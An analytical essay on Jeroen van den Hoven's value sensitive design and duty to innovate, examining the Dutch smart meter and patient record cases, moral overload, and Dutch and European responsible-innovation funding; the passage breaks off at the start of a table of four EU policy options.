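# Jeroen van den Hoven on value sensitive design and responsible innovation

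## Values as design requirements, and two Dutch projects that failed (to 2011)

Jeroen van den Hoven is a philosopher at Delft University of Technology who writes on the ethics of technology, especially information technology. He holds that many moral dilemmas arise from the way people have built things, that a better design can sometimes remove them, and that people then have a duty to look for one. His work combines value sensitive design and responsible innovation. Value sensitive design is a method that treats moral values as requirements from the start of a design. Responsible innovation is the wider idea that people who develop something new should take account of moral values and social needs early. It became a theme of European research policy, and van den Hoven chaired the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Options for Strengthening Responsible Research and Innovation*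 (2013).

### Values in artefacts

The information scientist Batya Friedman was among the first to formulate value sensitive design, in the 1990s, though van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, traces the idea to computer science at Stanford in the 1970s. Umbrello (2018) recounts in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* that Friedman and her colleague Peter Kahn wanted designers to account for human values in a principled way throughout the design process. Designers who follow the method make three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations they ask whom the technology will affect and which values are at stake, in empirical ones they study those people, and in technical ones they examine how particular features help or hinder the values. They must also consider people who never use the system but are affected by it, such as a patient whose doctor types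 into a database. Conventional design tends to leave these people out.

All this presupposes that artefacts can carry values. The stock example, from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is the low overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built across the parkways to Jones Beach, near New York. Cars could pass under them but buses could not, which kept away the poor and mainly Black residents who depended on buses. Van den Hoven concedes that Moses's motives remain in dispute. The general point holds regardless, since an overpass that low stops buses whatever its builder intended.

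Van den Hoven's own addition is largely a claim about what moral philosophers should be doing. As van den Hoven tells it in his *Introduction* to the collection *Designing in Ethics*, English-speaking ethics spent the early twentieth century on the meaning of moral terms. It took an "applied turn" in the 1960s, when philosophers began to write about war, abortion and the treatment of animals. But they mostly applied existing theories to options that somebody else had already fixed, and repeating Kant's view of lying has not made finance more honest. He therefore calls for a "design turn". He finds forerunners in John Rawls, whose principles of justice he reads as requirements for the design of institutions, and in Rawls's student Thomas Pogge, who asked how to build institutions that would meet them. An ethicist who faces a choice between A and B should also ask whether anyone could create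 an option C that satisfies every moral requirement at once. (His later argument about moral overload and the duty to innovate grows out of this question.)

Van den Hoven uses "design" broadly enough to include laws as well as technology. In one of his examples, many people pollute a river, each by a harmless amount. His option C is an enforceable legal duty not to pollute, perhaps supported by cheap water treatment. This broad meaning of design matters when judging the Dutch cases below.

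Van den Hoven wants engineers to include privacy, fairness and responsibility in their list of requirements as non-functional (he also says "supra-functional") requirements, with the same standing as the functional ones. A functional requirement states what task a system performs, such as calculating wages in a payroll program. A non-functional requirement states how the system must behave while doing so, for instance securely. His own examples of functional requirements include speed and storage capacity, which many engineers would call non-functional, but his argument does not depend on this classification. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, an abstract on what he calls the "front loading" of ethics, he argues that promises of patient-centred care or user privacy stay empty until someone writes them into specifications, standards and protocols.

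Doing this early runs into a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. At the start of a technology's development, designers can change almost anything but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, the design is hard to change. Van den Hoven acknowledges the dilemma and still favors acting early. His method helps designers use their early freedom but cannot give them the knowledge they lack, so it should work best where moral problems are easy to foresee.

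### A values hierarchy for a smart meter

A value such as privacy is too abstract to build directly, so van den Hoven uses a values hierarchy, a scheme he takes from his Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel. It breaks the value down into norms and each norm into concrete design requirements, which van den Hoven calls the "moral specs".

A smart electricity meter is a good example. It records consumption at short intervals and sends the readings to the grid operator, the company that runs the local network, which passes them to the household's energy supplier. Readings taken every ten seconds can reveal which television programme is on or whether there is a newborn in the house, according to research that Van Aubel and Poll cite in *Smart metering in the Netherlands* (2019), and even quarter-hourly readings give a detailed view of a household's life. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering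 and privacy in Europe*, add that the pattern of consumption may reveal whether a household observes Ramadan.

The rules and specifications that the Netherlands eventually adopted can be arranged in a hierarchy with privacy at the top. This hierarchy is a reconstruction after the fact, based on Van Aubel and Poll's description of the meter and the government's explanation of its 2010 legislation.

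| Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| Readings leave the home only as often as billing and usage summaries need | By default the operator collects a reading every two months, one for the annual bill, and one when the customer moves or changes supplier |
| Only the household sees its consumption in fine detail, unless it agrees otherwise | Ten-second data go to a port inside the home and the meter does not store them; suppliers get quarter-hourly values only with consent |
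| The operator runs the network without watching individual homes | The operator uses totals for a street or neighbourhood wherever these suffice |
| Outsiders cannot read or forge the data | The meter holds cryptographic keys to encrypt and authenticate what it sends |

The third row can be taken further. Van den Hoven points to work by Flavio Garcia and Bart Jacobs on homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers. It allows an operator to add up a neighbourhood's readings without decrypting those of any one home.

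Each step down the table is a judgement, since nobody could deduce "every two months" from "privacy". In 2008 the Dutch data protection authority accepted a scheme with compulsory daily readings. Two years later the government dropped the compulsory readings, under the same data protection act and in the name of the same value. The fourth row is less firm than it looks, because Van Aubel and Poll report that each operator decides whether to switch the cryptographic options on, and that some of these options have known weaknesses.

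### The smart meter in the upper house

Van den Hoven presents the Dutch smart meter as a lesson in neglected values. After some years of development, the government proposed a smart meter for every household to make the grid more efficient and help meet European targets for carbon dioxide. Privacy groups came to see the meter as a "spying device" that could record consumption every seven seconds and fill the electricity companies' databases. The upper house then rejected the plan on data protection grounds, and the European Commission feared that other countries would follow.

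The parliamentary record broadly supports this account but differs on some details. Two bills reached the lower house early in 2008. According to Cuijpers and Koops, both lawyers at Tilburg University, the bills obliged every household to accept a meter. Refusal would be an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to 17,000 euros or up to six months in prison. The meter would send the operator electricity readings every quarter of an hour and gas readings every hour, and the operator could cut off the supply remotely. Some hardware may have been able to take readings every seven seconds, but the bills did not provide for readings that frequent.

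In June 2008 the data protection authority advised that the plan broke the data protection act. The minister of economic affairs then required customers' consent for sending quarter-hourly and hourly readings to suppliers, but kept daily readings compulsory. This change satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed both bills in July.

The consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned a broader study. In October, in *Het wetsvoorstel ‘slimme meters’*, Cuijpers and Koops (2008) tested the plan against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, family life and the home. A state may interfere with these only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the public interests listed in the article and is "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity requires a pressing social need, no less invasive alternative, and benefits in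 proportion to the intrusion. Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the government had not shown the need for the detailed readings, the daily readings or the compulsory roll-out. A display inside the home, for example, might help people save energy at least as well without any reading leaving the house. The minister replied to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, that compulsory installation would contribute substantially to economic well-being, one of the interests listed in Article 8.

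Senators debated the bills on 24 March and 7 April 2009, raising concerns about the estimated benefits as well as privacy. In the first debate, one senator complained that the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 billion euros over fifty years, although the meters last fifteen years (Eerste Kamer, *Energie-efficiëntie*, 2009). In the second, a Labour senator asked for a full account of whether the bills complied with Article 8. The minister had said only that the government had tested this implicitly (Eerste Kamer, 2009).

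The Eerste Kamer cannot amend a bill, but it can threaten to vote one down until the minister promises a second bill that repairs the first. The minister promised to remove the obligation and the penalties. The house held no vote that day and suspended its treatment of the bills, so it did not formally reject them.

The repair bills followed in 2010. In the explanatory memorandum to one of them, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, the government stated that the upper house had objected mainly to compulsion. Households could now refuse the meter. If they accepted it, they could have the operator stop reading it remotely by switching it "administratively off", keep the default of two-monthly readings, or consent to more detailed ones. On 22 February 2011 the upper house passed the original bills and the repairs together, without debate or vote, as the Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken*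 (2011) records. Socialist Party senators had their opposition noted.

### The patient record

Van den Hoven's other case is the government's plan for a national electronic patient record, which would have let care providers across the country consult a patient's data. The upper house also rejected this project, in 2011. By his account, it did so over privacy and security, after ten years of development, lobbying, consultation and debate and an estimated 300 million euros in spending. He thinks such a system could have cut costs and made treatment safer.

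He gives the record only a short paragraph and names no feature that the engineers should have designed differently. The decade of work on it included consultation with stakeholders, which does not fit easily with his diagnosis. People had every chance to raise privacy, so either nobody listened or nobody turned what they heard into requirements. The second possibility would suit his argument well, but he does not show that it happened. His argument therefore depends mostly on the meter.

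### Would earlier attention to privacy have helped?

Van den Hoven claims that if engineers had taken privacy seriously from the start and built it into every level of the system, "these problems would probably not have arisen". This claim is about half right for the meter.

The bills passed in 2011 chiefly because the law was changed to include a right to refuse the meter, limits on readings and a rule of consent. The clause about six months in prison was a legal provision, so better encryption would not have removed it. Van Aubel and Poll report that the operators abandoned the remote off-switch when the large-scale roll-out began, because an attacker might have used it to disconnect homes or hospitals. The operators also chose to leave readings in the meter and fetch them on request, so no central database of household consumption exists. Both are the kind of measure van den Hoven has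 in mind, but at least the first came after parliament had approved the bills.

Van den Hoven could reply that, on his broad notion of design, a right to refuse is itself a design feature, and he does say that the planners could have offered households choices. This reply is fair, but if every legal amendment that rescues a project counts as design, the claim that better design would have rescued it could hardly be false.

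His point about timing has better support. The minister wrote in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2009) that, before any law was in force, the three largest operators had fitted about 240,000 remotely readable meters at 135,000 addresses, and one supplier had fitted some 200,000 more. The meters were reaching Collingridge's later stage while senators were still debating. This made the off-switch harder to disable, because operators had to update the software in meters already installed, and some meters could not take the update. In *Britain's smart meter programme*, Brown (2014) found that early decisions in Britain harmed privacy and that detailed rules on data processing, added later, only partly repaired the damage.

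Few Dutch households refused a smart meter once they had the right to. Nearly 3 million had one by the end of 2016. Van Aubel and Poll report that in 2017 about 10% of consumers refused a meter and 2% had theirs switched administratively off, and that a fifth of the refusers did so because of press reports that the meters were inaccurate. In 2008 the grid operators had told the Eerste Kamer (2008) that the scheme could reach its goals only with a complete roll-out, and the voluntary roll-out came fairly close to that.

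It is less clear that the new arrangement reconciled privacy with saving energy, as van den Hoven says a good design would have done. The cost-benefit analysis most often cited for the Netherlands assumed savings of 3.2% on electricity and 3.7% on gas, but actual savings have averaged about 1%. Van Aubel and Poll blame the lack of feedback, since people who get a summary every two months learn too late what they used. In research by the supplier Eneco, customers with its home display saved 3.2% on electricity and 6.1% on gas. A display takes its data from the meter's port inside the house, so no data need leave the house. Displays were therefore a real option C, good for both privacy and energy saving, and Cuijpers and Koops had suggested them in 2008. The government left displays to the market, and by 2017 only 18% of households with a smart meter used any energy management service, most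 of them without a display. Van den Hoven does not mention displays, though they are probably the best evidence in the affair for his way of thinking.

Other conflicts remained. If a meter breaks, the readings stored in it are lost, including those needed for billing. An operator that cannot read a meter is slower to notice fraud or a fault.

The right to refuse has since narrowed. Since 1 January 2026 every small connection must have a smart or digital meter, according to the Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette. Operators must pass on the details of customers who have not had one installed so that an inspectorate can enforce the rule. Netbeheer Nederland, the grid operators' association, explains in its *FAQ Energiewet* (2025) why customers have to replace their old meter. But further rules in the Staatscourant (2025) still allow meters that cannot communicate, or whose communication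 the operator has switched off. The state therefore compels people to have a modern meter but not to send data from it. The bills of 2008 had combined the two requirements, which a designer who began with the norm about who may see the data might have separated from the start.

### Whose values?

Van den Hoven considers two objections to building values into technology. One is moralism, the concern that perhaps designers should not build in values at all. The other is relativism, the concern that people's values differ, and he mentions research suggesting that even Europeans share no coherent and stable set. He answers both by arguing that technology cannot be neutral, because any product favours some conception of the good life over others, whether or not anyone intended it. Designers who decline to discuss values therefore leave them to commercial forces, routine and bad intentions. He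 thinks designers should instead state the values openly, see how they work out in practice and adjust.

This is a strong reply to moralism. A meter that sends readings to the operator every quarter of an hour puts the efficiency of the grid above the privacy of the home, even if nobody ever argued for that ranking. The reply is weaker against relativism, because a designer can't infer which values should be built in from the fact that some will be. A designer can also be explicit about bad values, as Moses was in the version of the story that van den Hoven prefers.

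Noëmi Manders-Huits, who had written a handbook chapter on value sensitive design with van den Hoven in 2009, pressed this point in a 2011 article. She argued that the method has no explicit ethical theory for settling trade-offs between values. She also argued that its users risk treating what stakeholders happen to value as what is in fact valuable, when a survey can establish only the former. Umbrello's criticism is psychological. He argues that although value sensitive design is presented as founded on universal moral values, most of the values that designers actually put in come from intuition, and intuitions about unfamiliar technology are especially prone to bias. His modest remedy is for designers to keep their intuitions and use simple rules of thumb to correct for bias. He does not think that they need objective values, so his remedy does not answer Manders-Huits's question about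 how to settle trade-offs.

In the meter case, human rights law supplied the missing theory. Article 8 gave the critics a sequence of questions to ask and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the data, and Cuijpers and Koops could use it to identify which readings had to be dropped. Value sensitive design has no equivalent. Van den Hoven's list of relevant values includes wellbeing, justice, equality, democracy and efficiency, but he does not rank them.

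## Moral overload and the duty to innovate (2011 to 2013)

Van den Hoven responds to the lack of a ranking by looking for a third option that makes one unnecessary. He and his Delft colleagues Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel argued for this approach in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, published online in 2011 and in print in 2012. Engineers who face conflicting requirements, such as safety and efficiency, usually weigh them and decide which should give way. But because a conflict between obligations depends partly on how the world happens to be, people can sometimes remove it by changing the world.

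### When no option is good enough

The three follow the philosopher Bernard Williams in defining a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do *a*, ought to do *b*, and cannot do both. Many philosophers use a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas*, a conflict is a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. He should keep it, because preventing harm matters more than returning things on time, so he faces a conflict but not a dilemma. Sartre's student, who wants to fight the Germans but is his mother's only consolation, is a better candidate. At least one of the examples van den Hoven and his colleagues give, a parent torn between a baby and a party, would fail the stricter definition.

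They take the idea of moral overload from the economist Timur Kuran. His *Moral overload and its alleviation* (1998) begins with a traveller in a hurry to leave a roadside restaurant. The bill is $13.64 and a 15% tip would be about $2.05, but the traveller has only notes of $5, $10 and $50. Rather than wait for change from the $50, the traveller leaves $15, which gives the waitress $1.36, and drives off feeling a bit guilty.

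Kuran calls the options that are physically and practically open to an agent the opportunity set, *X*. Each of the agent's values comes with a threshold, a minimum that an acceptable option has to reach. The options that reach every threshold form the moral opportunity set, *Xm*:

*Xm* = { *x* in *X* : *v*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *m*ᵢ for every value *i* }

Here *v*ᵢ(*x*) is the degree to which option *x* realises value *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the minimum for that value. An agent suffers from moral overload when *Xm* is empty.

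Suppose, for example, that planners score electricity meters out of 10 for grid efficiency and for privacy, and accept nothing below 6 on either.

| Meter | Grid efficiency | Privacy | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a reading every few seconds | 9 | 2 | No |
| Sends one reading a year | 2 | 9 | No |
| Aggregates data locally and sends only totals | 7 | 8 | Yes |

Until someone invents the aggregating meter, *Xm* is empty, so the planners will fail to satisfy one of their values whatever they do. Once the meter is invented, *Xm* has one member.

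The planners only need to know whether they have enough privacy and enough efficiency, not how much privacy a point of efficiency is worth, which is an advantage over ordinary weighing. But the outcome depends heavily on where they set the thresholds. If they accepted a 2 for privacy, the meter that reports every few seconds would pass and there would be no overload to relieve. If they insisted on a 9 for both values, even the aggregating meter would fail. Van den Hoven and his colleagues do not explain how to set the thresholds.

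### What a justified choice leaves behind

Without the aggregating meter, planners who added up the scores would find a tie at 11 points each. Giving efficiency more weight would break the tie but would not give the household any privacy. For some values, no such compensation is possible. No amount of money makes up for the loss of a dear friend, for example. So even people who choose correctly can leave a duty unfulfilled and regret it. Van den Hoven and his colleagues call this the moral residue.

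Kuran lists several other ways people cope. Some lower a threshold for the occasion but keep the value. They may do more than their duty next time to make up for it, or find a trick that gets round the value without formally discarding it, which Kuran calls casuistry. They may also talk themselves out of the conflict, like someone who feels bad about the pollution from driving and decides that the train is more comfortable anyway because one can read on it. Others avoid the choice, or apply different values in different parts of their lives. Some revise their values, which Kuran calls moral reconstruction.

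Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that these strategies can be useful but think that most leave the residue in place and that some are ways of neglecting one's responsibilities. Revising a value would remove the residue, but they quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who warns that people who change a moral code to avoid dilemmas always make it less demanding. The distress of a dilemma is only a fact about the agent's state of mind, and Hansson writes that letting it determine how much we owe to others is "tantamount to an abdication of morality".

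A milder revision groups the conflicting values under a broader one. The Brundtland commission did this in 1987 by defining sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The broader value may help people choose, but growth and environmental protection can still conflict within it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a duty remains after a justified choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely, but she has done nothing wrong. Those who deny that genuine dilemmas exist can explain all moral residue this way, as regret without an unfulfilled duty. Such regret might still drive an inventor to look for something better, but it does not show that anyone has a duty to look, so the argument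 for a duty to innovate needs another premise.

### Marcus's principle

Van den Hoven and his colleagues drew on a principle from a 1980 article by the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, which holds that people ought to act in such a way that, if they ought to do X and ought to do Y, they can do both. Marcus was defending the view that conflicting rules need not be inconsistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and also be candid with the court. Knowing that clients never commit perjury in some possible world does not help these lawyers in the actual one. Marcus's principle at least tells them to bring the actual world closer to that possible world.

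In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, the principle is O(OA & OB → M(A & B)), where O stands for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is possible that". This means it ought to be that if A and B are both obligatory, then it is possible to do both.

If "ought" already implied "can", as many philosophers believe, there would be nothing left to bring about. Van den Hoven and his colleagues reply that "can" has many senses. Whatever is obligatory must be logically possible, but it need not be affordable, politically feasible or, in their example, possible with your left thumb. "Ought" does not imply "can" in these last three senses, so it makes sense to say that it should do so.

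"Can" also depends on the available technology. It may be impossible to do both A and B with today's technology but possible with a more advanced one, T. They argue that people who ought to do both should then look for T. Their derivation includes the condition that A and B are possible *only* with T. This restricts the result more than their discussion suggests, because many conflicts have other remedies. According to *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, governments that had cut health-care budgets made dilemmas more likely once the pandemic came, and the obvious remedy there was to spend more.

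The formula also has a loophole, because people can satisfy it by having fewer obligations. It is a conditional, and a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Someone who never makes two incompatible promises satisfies it this way, as the three philosophers point out, and that is usually wise. But a government that stops caring about privacy satisfies it too. Only Hansson's warning, which is a separate premise, rules this out.

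Van de Poel later tried to separate acceptable revisions from mere weakening. As Norbert Paulo explains in his review of *Designing in Ethics*, many conflicts arise between specific rules rather than the values behind them, so people can sometimes restate a rule in a way that still serves its value. For example, a rule that no reading may leave the home conflicts with running a grid, but a rule that no reading may identify a household perhaps does not. Whether the new rule protects privacy just as well is a matter of judgement, and a designer under pressure will be tempted to decide that it does.

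### From baby phones to precision weapons

The paper gives four examples of technology that removes a conflict. In the simplest, your new neighbours invite you to a house-warming party and you feel obliged to go, but you must look after your baby and no babysitter is available. An ancient Greek could not have met both obligations, but you can by taking a baby phone to the party. The paper adds that if baby phones did not exist, somebody should invent them.

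Their next example is camera surveillance. A society wants both security and privacy, but cameras in public places provide security and take away privacy. "Smart" camera systems are supposed to preserve the security while limiting the flow of personal data.

Precision weapons are a harder case. A state may be obliged to destroy an enemy's weapons of mass destruction and also not to kill innocent people. Precise or non-lethal weapons would ideally let it meet both obligations. Van den Hoven and his colleagues add that they only want to show the logic of military thinking, and that someone would have to establish independently whether such weapons do what their makers promise. The same caveat should also apply to the smart cameras, which they present as a success without any evidence about security or privacy.

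They go on to propose that moral residues, together with Marcus's principle, can and "often do" drive technological progress. They give little support for "often", since only their remaining example describes a moral conflict leading to new technology. In it, they credit Germany's strength in environmental technology to the Green Party, which they say was very influential in the 1960s and insisted on reconciling growth with the environment. The German Greens did not become a party until 1980. Environmental politics may well have encouraged clean technology in Germany, but showing this would require a proper history.

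Van den Hoven concludes that engineers have a duty, besides their ordinary tasks, to make sure through their designs that they and other people can do what they ought to do. He calls this a meta-task responsibility and recommends value sensitive design as a way of fulfilling it.

Van den Hoven later illustrated this attitude with the trolley problem, in which a bystander must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Engineers often reply that nobody should have built a railway like that. He admits that they are missing the point of the thought experiment but thinks philosophers should learn from them. Paulo is unimpressed and wonders which applied ethicist would have rejected Marcus's principle. It is hard to think of one, but people who agree that preventing dilemmas is good can still disagree about whether engineers have a duty to prevent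 them and when a new technology is the best way to do it.

### The duty in its later form

Van den Hoven stated the duty to innovate explicitly in *Value sensitive design and responsible innovation* (2013). In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, he restates it as follows. Suppose that at time t1 we cannot satisfy two or more of our moral values or obligations together, but by innovating we can change the world so that we can satisfy them all at a later time t2. Then at t1 we have a moral obligation to innovate. This is a second-order obligation, because it concerns our ability to meet other obligations, such as those to protect privacy and security.

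He adds that this obligation, unlike ordinary ones, does not imply "can". We may have to innovate even though success is not guaranteed. This fits badly with the principle he has just stated, under which we have the duty only if we *can* bring about the change.

He probably means that we can have a duty to try without knowing whether we will succeed. Umbrello reads him similarly in *What do Trollies Teach Us About Responsible Innovation?*, writing that designers will not manage to embody every relevant value in every design, but that the obligation motivates them to look for ways of doing so. This position is sensible, and it means that "ought" implies "can" after all, since people can try.

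If the duty is to try, people at t1 need to know how good the prospects must be and how much they should spend. Van den Hoven does not discuss this. Engineers' time and public money are also needed for other obligations, so the duty to innovate can add to the overload it is meant to relieve. People also have to act between t1 and t2. The Dutch government could not stop measuring electricity while cryptographers worked on a better meter. During that period, people still have to answer the question Manders-Huits had raised about how to settle trade-offs.

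The chapter also defines responsible innovation as an activity or process that may produce previously unknown designs which, once implemented, expand the set of feasible options for solving a set of moral problems. The designs can be physical, such as a building, conceptual, such as a mathematical theory, or institutional, such as a law. Van den Hoven adds conditions about what the innovators must be able to know and evaluate. But the definition itself requires only more ways of solving some set of moral problems, so a technology that provides them while creating new problems elsewhere would fit it.

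### Progress in some dimensions only

The three philosophers recognized this difficulty in the 2011 paper. Farmers in many Western countries now get more grain from each hectare than they used to, but less from each unit of energy. Van den Hoven and his colleagues therefore count an innovation as moral progress when it improves all relevant value dimensions.

This test is safe, but few innovations would pass it. On the invented scores above, a country that switches to the aggregating meter from yearly readings gains five points for efficiency and loses one for privacy. A country that switches to it from the meter that reports every few seconds gains six for privacy and loses two for efficiency. Both countries now have a meter that reaches every threshold, which neither had before, but neither has improved in all dimensions. Asking whether each value now reaches its threshold would suit the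 argument better.

They also concede that a "technological fix" may address only the part of a problem that technology can solve. Hunger, for instance, may have less to do with how much food the world can produce than with who has food, income and land. In the later chapter van den Hoven takes no position on whether technical solutions genuinely solve moral problems. His principle gives him a partial defence. If larger harvests do not enable us to meet our obligation to feed the hungry, the duty to innovate remains. He can also point out that land reform is an institutional innovation. But somebody has to describe a conflict before anyone can design a way to resolve it, and engineers who describe a conflict between cameras and privacy have already assumed that cameras make people safe.

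New technology can create dilemmas as well as remove them. Nuclear power provides reliable energy with low greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves waste that people must store for thousands of years, which raises a question of justice between generations. The three philosophers point to further innovation as a remedy, in the form of work on new reactors and fuel cycles. Prenatal testing gives parents a choice they did not have before. If they learn that their child will probably have a certain disease, they may have to weigh the value of a life against the value of avoiding suffering. The philosophers offer no remedy for this dilemma, and they say one can wonder whether developing such tests, or technologies of human enhancement, is compatible with Marcus's principle at all.

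In Kuran's model, adding an option can never empty the moral opportunity set as long as the values, the thresholds and the old options stay the same, because whatever was acceptable before is still acceptable. An innovation can therefore create overload only if it takes options away or changes what people require. Nuclear power takes an option away, since once the waste exists nobody can choose to leave none behind. Prenatal testing changes what people require by making parents answerable for something that used to be a matter of chance. A definition of responsible innovation based only on the options gained will miss both effects.

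A more general objection comes from Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that technology changes morality, including the standards people use to judge progress. Van den Hoven and his colleagues agree that contraceptives changed sexual morals. But they think technology rarely changes *fundamental* values, so we can usually judge by the values we have now. They give no evidence that such changes are rare. Smaller changes are also a problem for their argument. People who get used to cameras may still value privacy but expect less of it. Their threshold would then have dropped without anyone deciding to lower it, and a camera they once found unacceptable would pass, which in the model looks the same as moral progress.

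### Does progress need moral struggle?

If regret over unfulfilled duties drives people to innovate, then technology that spares them the regret might also slow progress. Lily Frank (2019) examined a broader version of this worry in *What Do We Have to Lose?*. She imagined a "moral Shangri-La" in which drugs, nudges and cleverly designed surroundings make it easy to behave well, and assumed for the sake of argument that these technologies work and steer people toward what is actually right.

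Frank considers several ways struggle might help. Guilt can make people reflect on their priorities. Distress can make them act, as when nurses who cannot give the care they think is right become whistleblowers. Inner conflict may have helped produce new strategies such as nonviolent resistance, and people who never struggle may become complacent.

She nevertheless concludes that progress does not depend on struggle. She argues first that people in Shangri-La might already be as good as they can be, with no progress left to make, though she admits that this is too optimistic. Her better argument is that there are other routes to progress. A doctor who gets an automatic reminder to greet patients warmly has more attention left for deciding whether a patient with mild dementia is competent to refuse life-saving treatment. People who behave consistently well in one respect may also notice similar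 cases that they had overlooked. Frank thinks that this is how the recognition of gay rights in the United States gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people.

These examples support her claim that struggle is not necessary, but they do not show that progress would be as fast without it. Frank leaves open whether struggle has some other value.

Frank also understands progress differently, as the discovery and application of new values or a new sensitivity to harm, whereas van den Hoven and his colleagues mean a better ability to meet existing obligations. A technology could bring progress in their sense and hinder it in hers. A smart camera, for example, might satisfy everyone's present idea of privacy so well that nobody thought about privacy any more. Still, the worry applies less to van den Hoven's examples than to Frank's. A drug that makes people kinder changes how they decide,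 while a baby phone changes only what they can do, and parents who own one still have to judge whether the baby is safe.

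## Dutch and European research funding (2005 to now)

Van den Hoven helped to persuade public funders to pay for the search for better options. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) runs a programme called Maatschappelijk Verantwoord Innoveren (MVI), roughly "socially responsible innovation". He initiated it in 2005, according to TU Delft's *Spreading the Responsible Innovation Approach*, an account of his own department's work. *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) says it has run since 2008. The dates can both be right if the programme took three years to set up. Either way, it began before the upper house delayed the smart meter and rejected the patient record, so those failures cannot have prompted it. Delft now cites both as the kind of trouble that responsible innovation should prevent.

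### How an MVI project worked

Six ministries paid for the programme, as van den Hoven's expert group noted in its 2013 report for the European Commission. In a call for proposals, NWO (2016) invited researchers from several disciplines to form a consortium with at least one private partner and to work on ethical and social questions from the start. A small project could get 125,000 euros and a large one up to 500,000, mostly for postdoctoral researchers and for replacing senior staff while they worked on the project. An advisory board of academics and people from outside universities judged the proposals on their scientific quality, approach to responsible innovation and usefulness to society. NWO expected early attention to ethics to prevent complicated changes later. It added, much as van den Hoven does, that ethical requirements could drive innovation instead of holding it back.

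Four years later NWO came close to restating his argument about moral overload. Its *HTSM MVI top-up* (2020), a call for additions to high-tech projects, said that values such as security and privacy can conflict, and that innovators should look for solutions that do justice to all the relevant values. It suggested research questions, such as which prejudices are built into sensor systems and what ethics belongs in the algorithms of a self-driving car.

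The terms of the grant fitted this aim badly. Only the leaders of 22 projects that NWO had already chosen to fund could apply. The budget was 500,000 euros and each grant was between 100,000 and 250,000, so at most five projects could get one. Some leaders had written about MVI in their original proposals, but the others could apply too. In many cases, then, the ethicists would have joined after the engineers had planned the research and won the money for it. They might still have been able to change the eventual product, since much of this research was far from the market. But adding ethics to a plan that others have already made is close to the practice that van den Hoven set out to replace.

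### The private partner

The government made MVI a cross-cutting theme of its Top Sectors policy, an industrial policy that supports core sectors of the Dutch economy. Van der Molen, Ludwig and colleagues criticised this connection in *Global challenges, Dutch solutions?* (2019), which drew on 35 policy documents, interviews with nine experts and policymakers, and a workshop. They found that Dutch policymakers tend to treat economic and social benefits as if they always went together. Some interviewees described social challenges as a "revenue model" or as the markets of tomorrow.

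They credit MVI with building a Dutch research community but object to its matching-funds rule, which required projects to secure private money before they could get public money. In their view, this excluded every project whose applicants could not show that economic and social interests were in harmony.

That is a little too sweeping. A company may pay for research without knowing whether it will like the results, and in 2016 NWO let public bodies contribute part of the matching money. Van der Molen and colleagues also do not name a project that failed for lack of a partner. Still, the bias they describe is plausible. Before the smart meter bills, for example, energy suppliers would have had little reason to help pay for a study of whether they needed detailed household readings at all. The consumers' association ended up commissioning such a study.

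The rule also affects the evidence for van den Hoven's thesis. If every project needs a company to share the cost, each solution has to be commercially interesting as well as meet the thresholds for privacy, safety and so on. Researchers will then seldom study conflicts that can be resolved only at a company's expense. The conflicts they do study will make moral conflicts look easier to resolve by design than they are in general.

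NWO dropped the co-financing requirement for the 2020 top-ups. But eligible projects had to contribute to the research agenda of the high-tech top sector or to the Top Sectors' shared theme of information technology, so industrial priorities had already influenced the selection.

Co-financing was still a problem in 2026. Nationaal Actieplan Integrale Innovatie's *Verkenning naar de verankering van sociaal-maatschappelijke aspecten in onderzoeks- en innovatieprogramma’s* (2026), a review of more than a dozen Dutch programmes including MVI, found that compulsory contributions sometimes keep out relevant social organisations. Partners may also assume that whoever pays most should have most say. Researchers from the social sciences and humanities often join only at the end, when the remaining question is whether people will accept the technology. Engineers and scientists working on technology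 at an early stage told the reviewers that they often saw little point in an integrated approach and that it could get in the way of their goals. This is awkward for van den Hoven, because a design is easiest to change at that stage. The review does not show how MVI performed compared with the other programmes.

MVI itself has become less visible. Maastricht University's *NWO-MVI*, a record of one academic's committee work, lists selection committees in 2018, 2020 and 2021, the last two for top-ups to other research. The reviewers of 2026 included MVI in their review, but none of the model projects they listed came from it. Topsector Energie (2022), the energy branch of the Top Sectors policy, set up its own programme, also called MVI, because social questions were getting too little attention in energy projects. It observed that proposals built around social innovation sometimes count as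 less innovative than proposals for new products.

### Four options for Europe

The European Commission calls its policy in this field responsible research and innovation (RRI). Van den Hoven's expert group was tasked with advising the Commission on how to promote it. The group concluded that nobody in the system had much reason to care about ethics early on. Companies respond to prices, which leave out many social costs, and universities reward publications and marketable results.

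Besides the smart meter and the patient record, the group cited genetically modified crops, which fit the diagnosis less well. The Commission had spent more than 300 million euros since 1982 on researching their safety. Most Europeans still did not support genetically modified food, and safety was the issue that divided supporters from opponents. Van den Hoven could reply that testing a product for safety is different from designing it around what people want, but the case shows that paying for research on a value is not enough to win public support.

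The group compared four options.

| Option | What the EU would do | Main drawback, according to the group |
|---|---|---|
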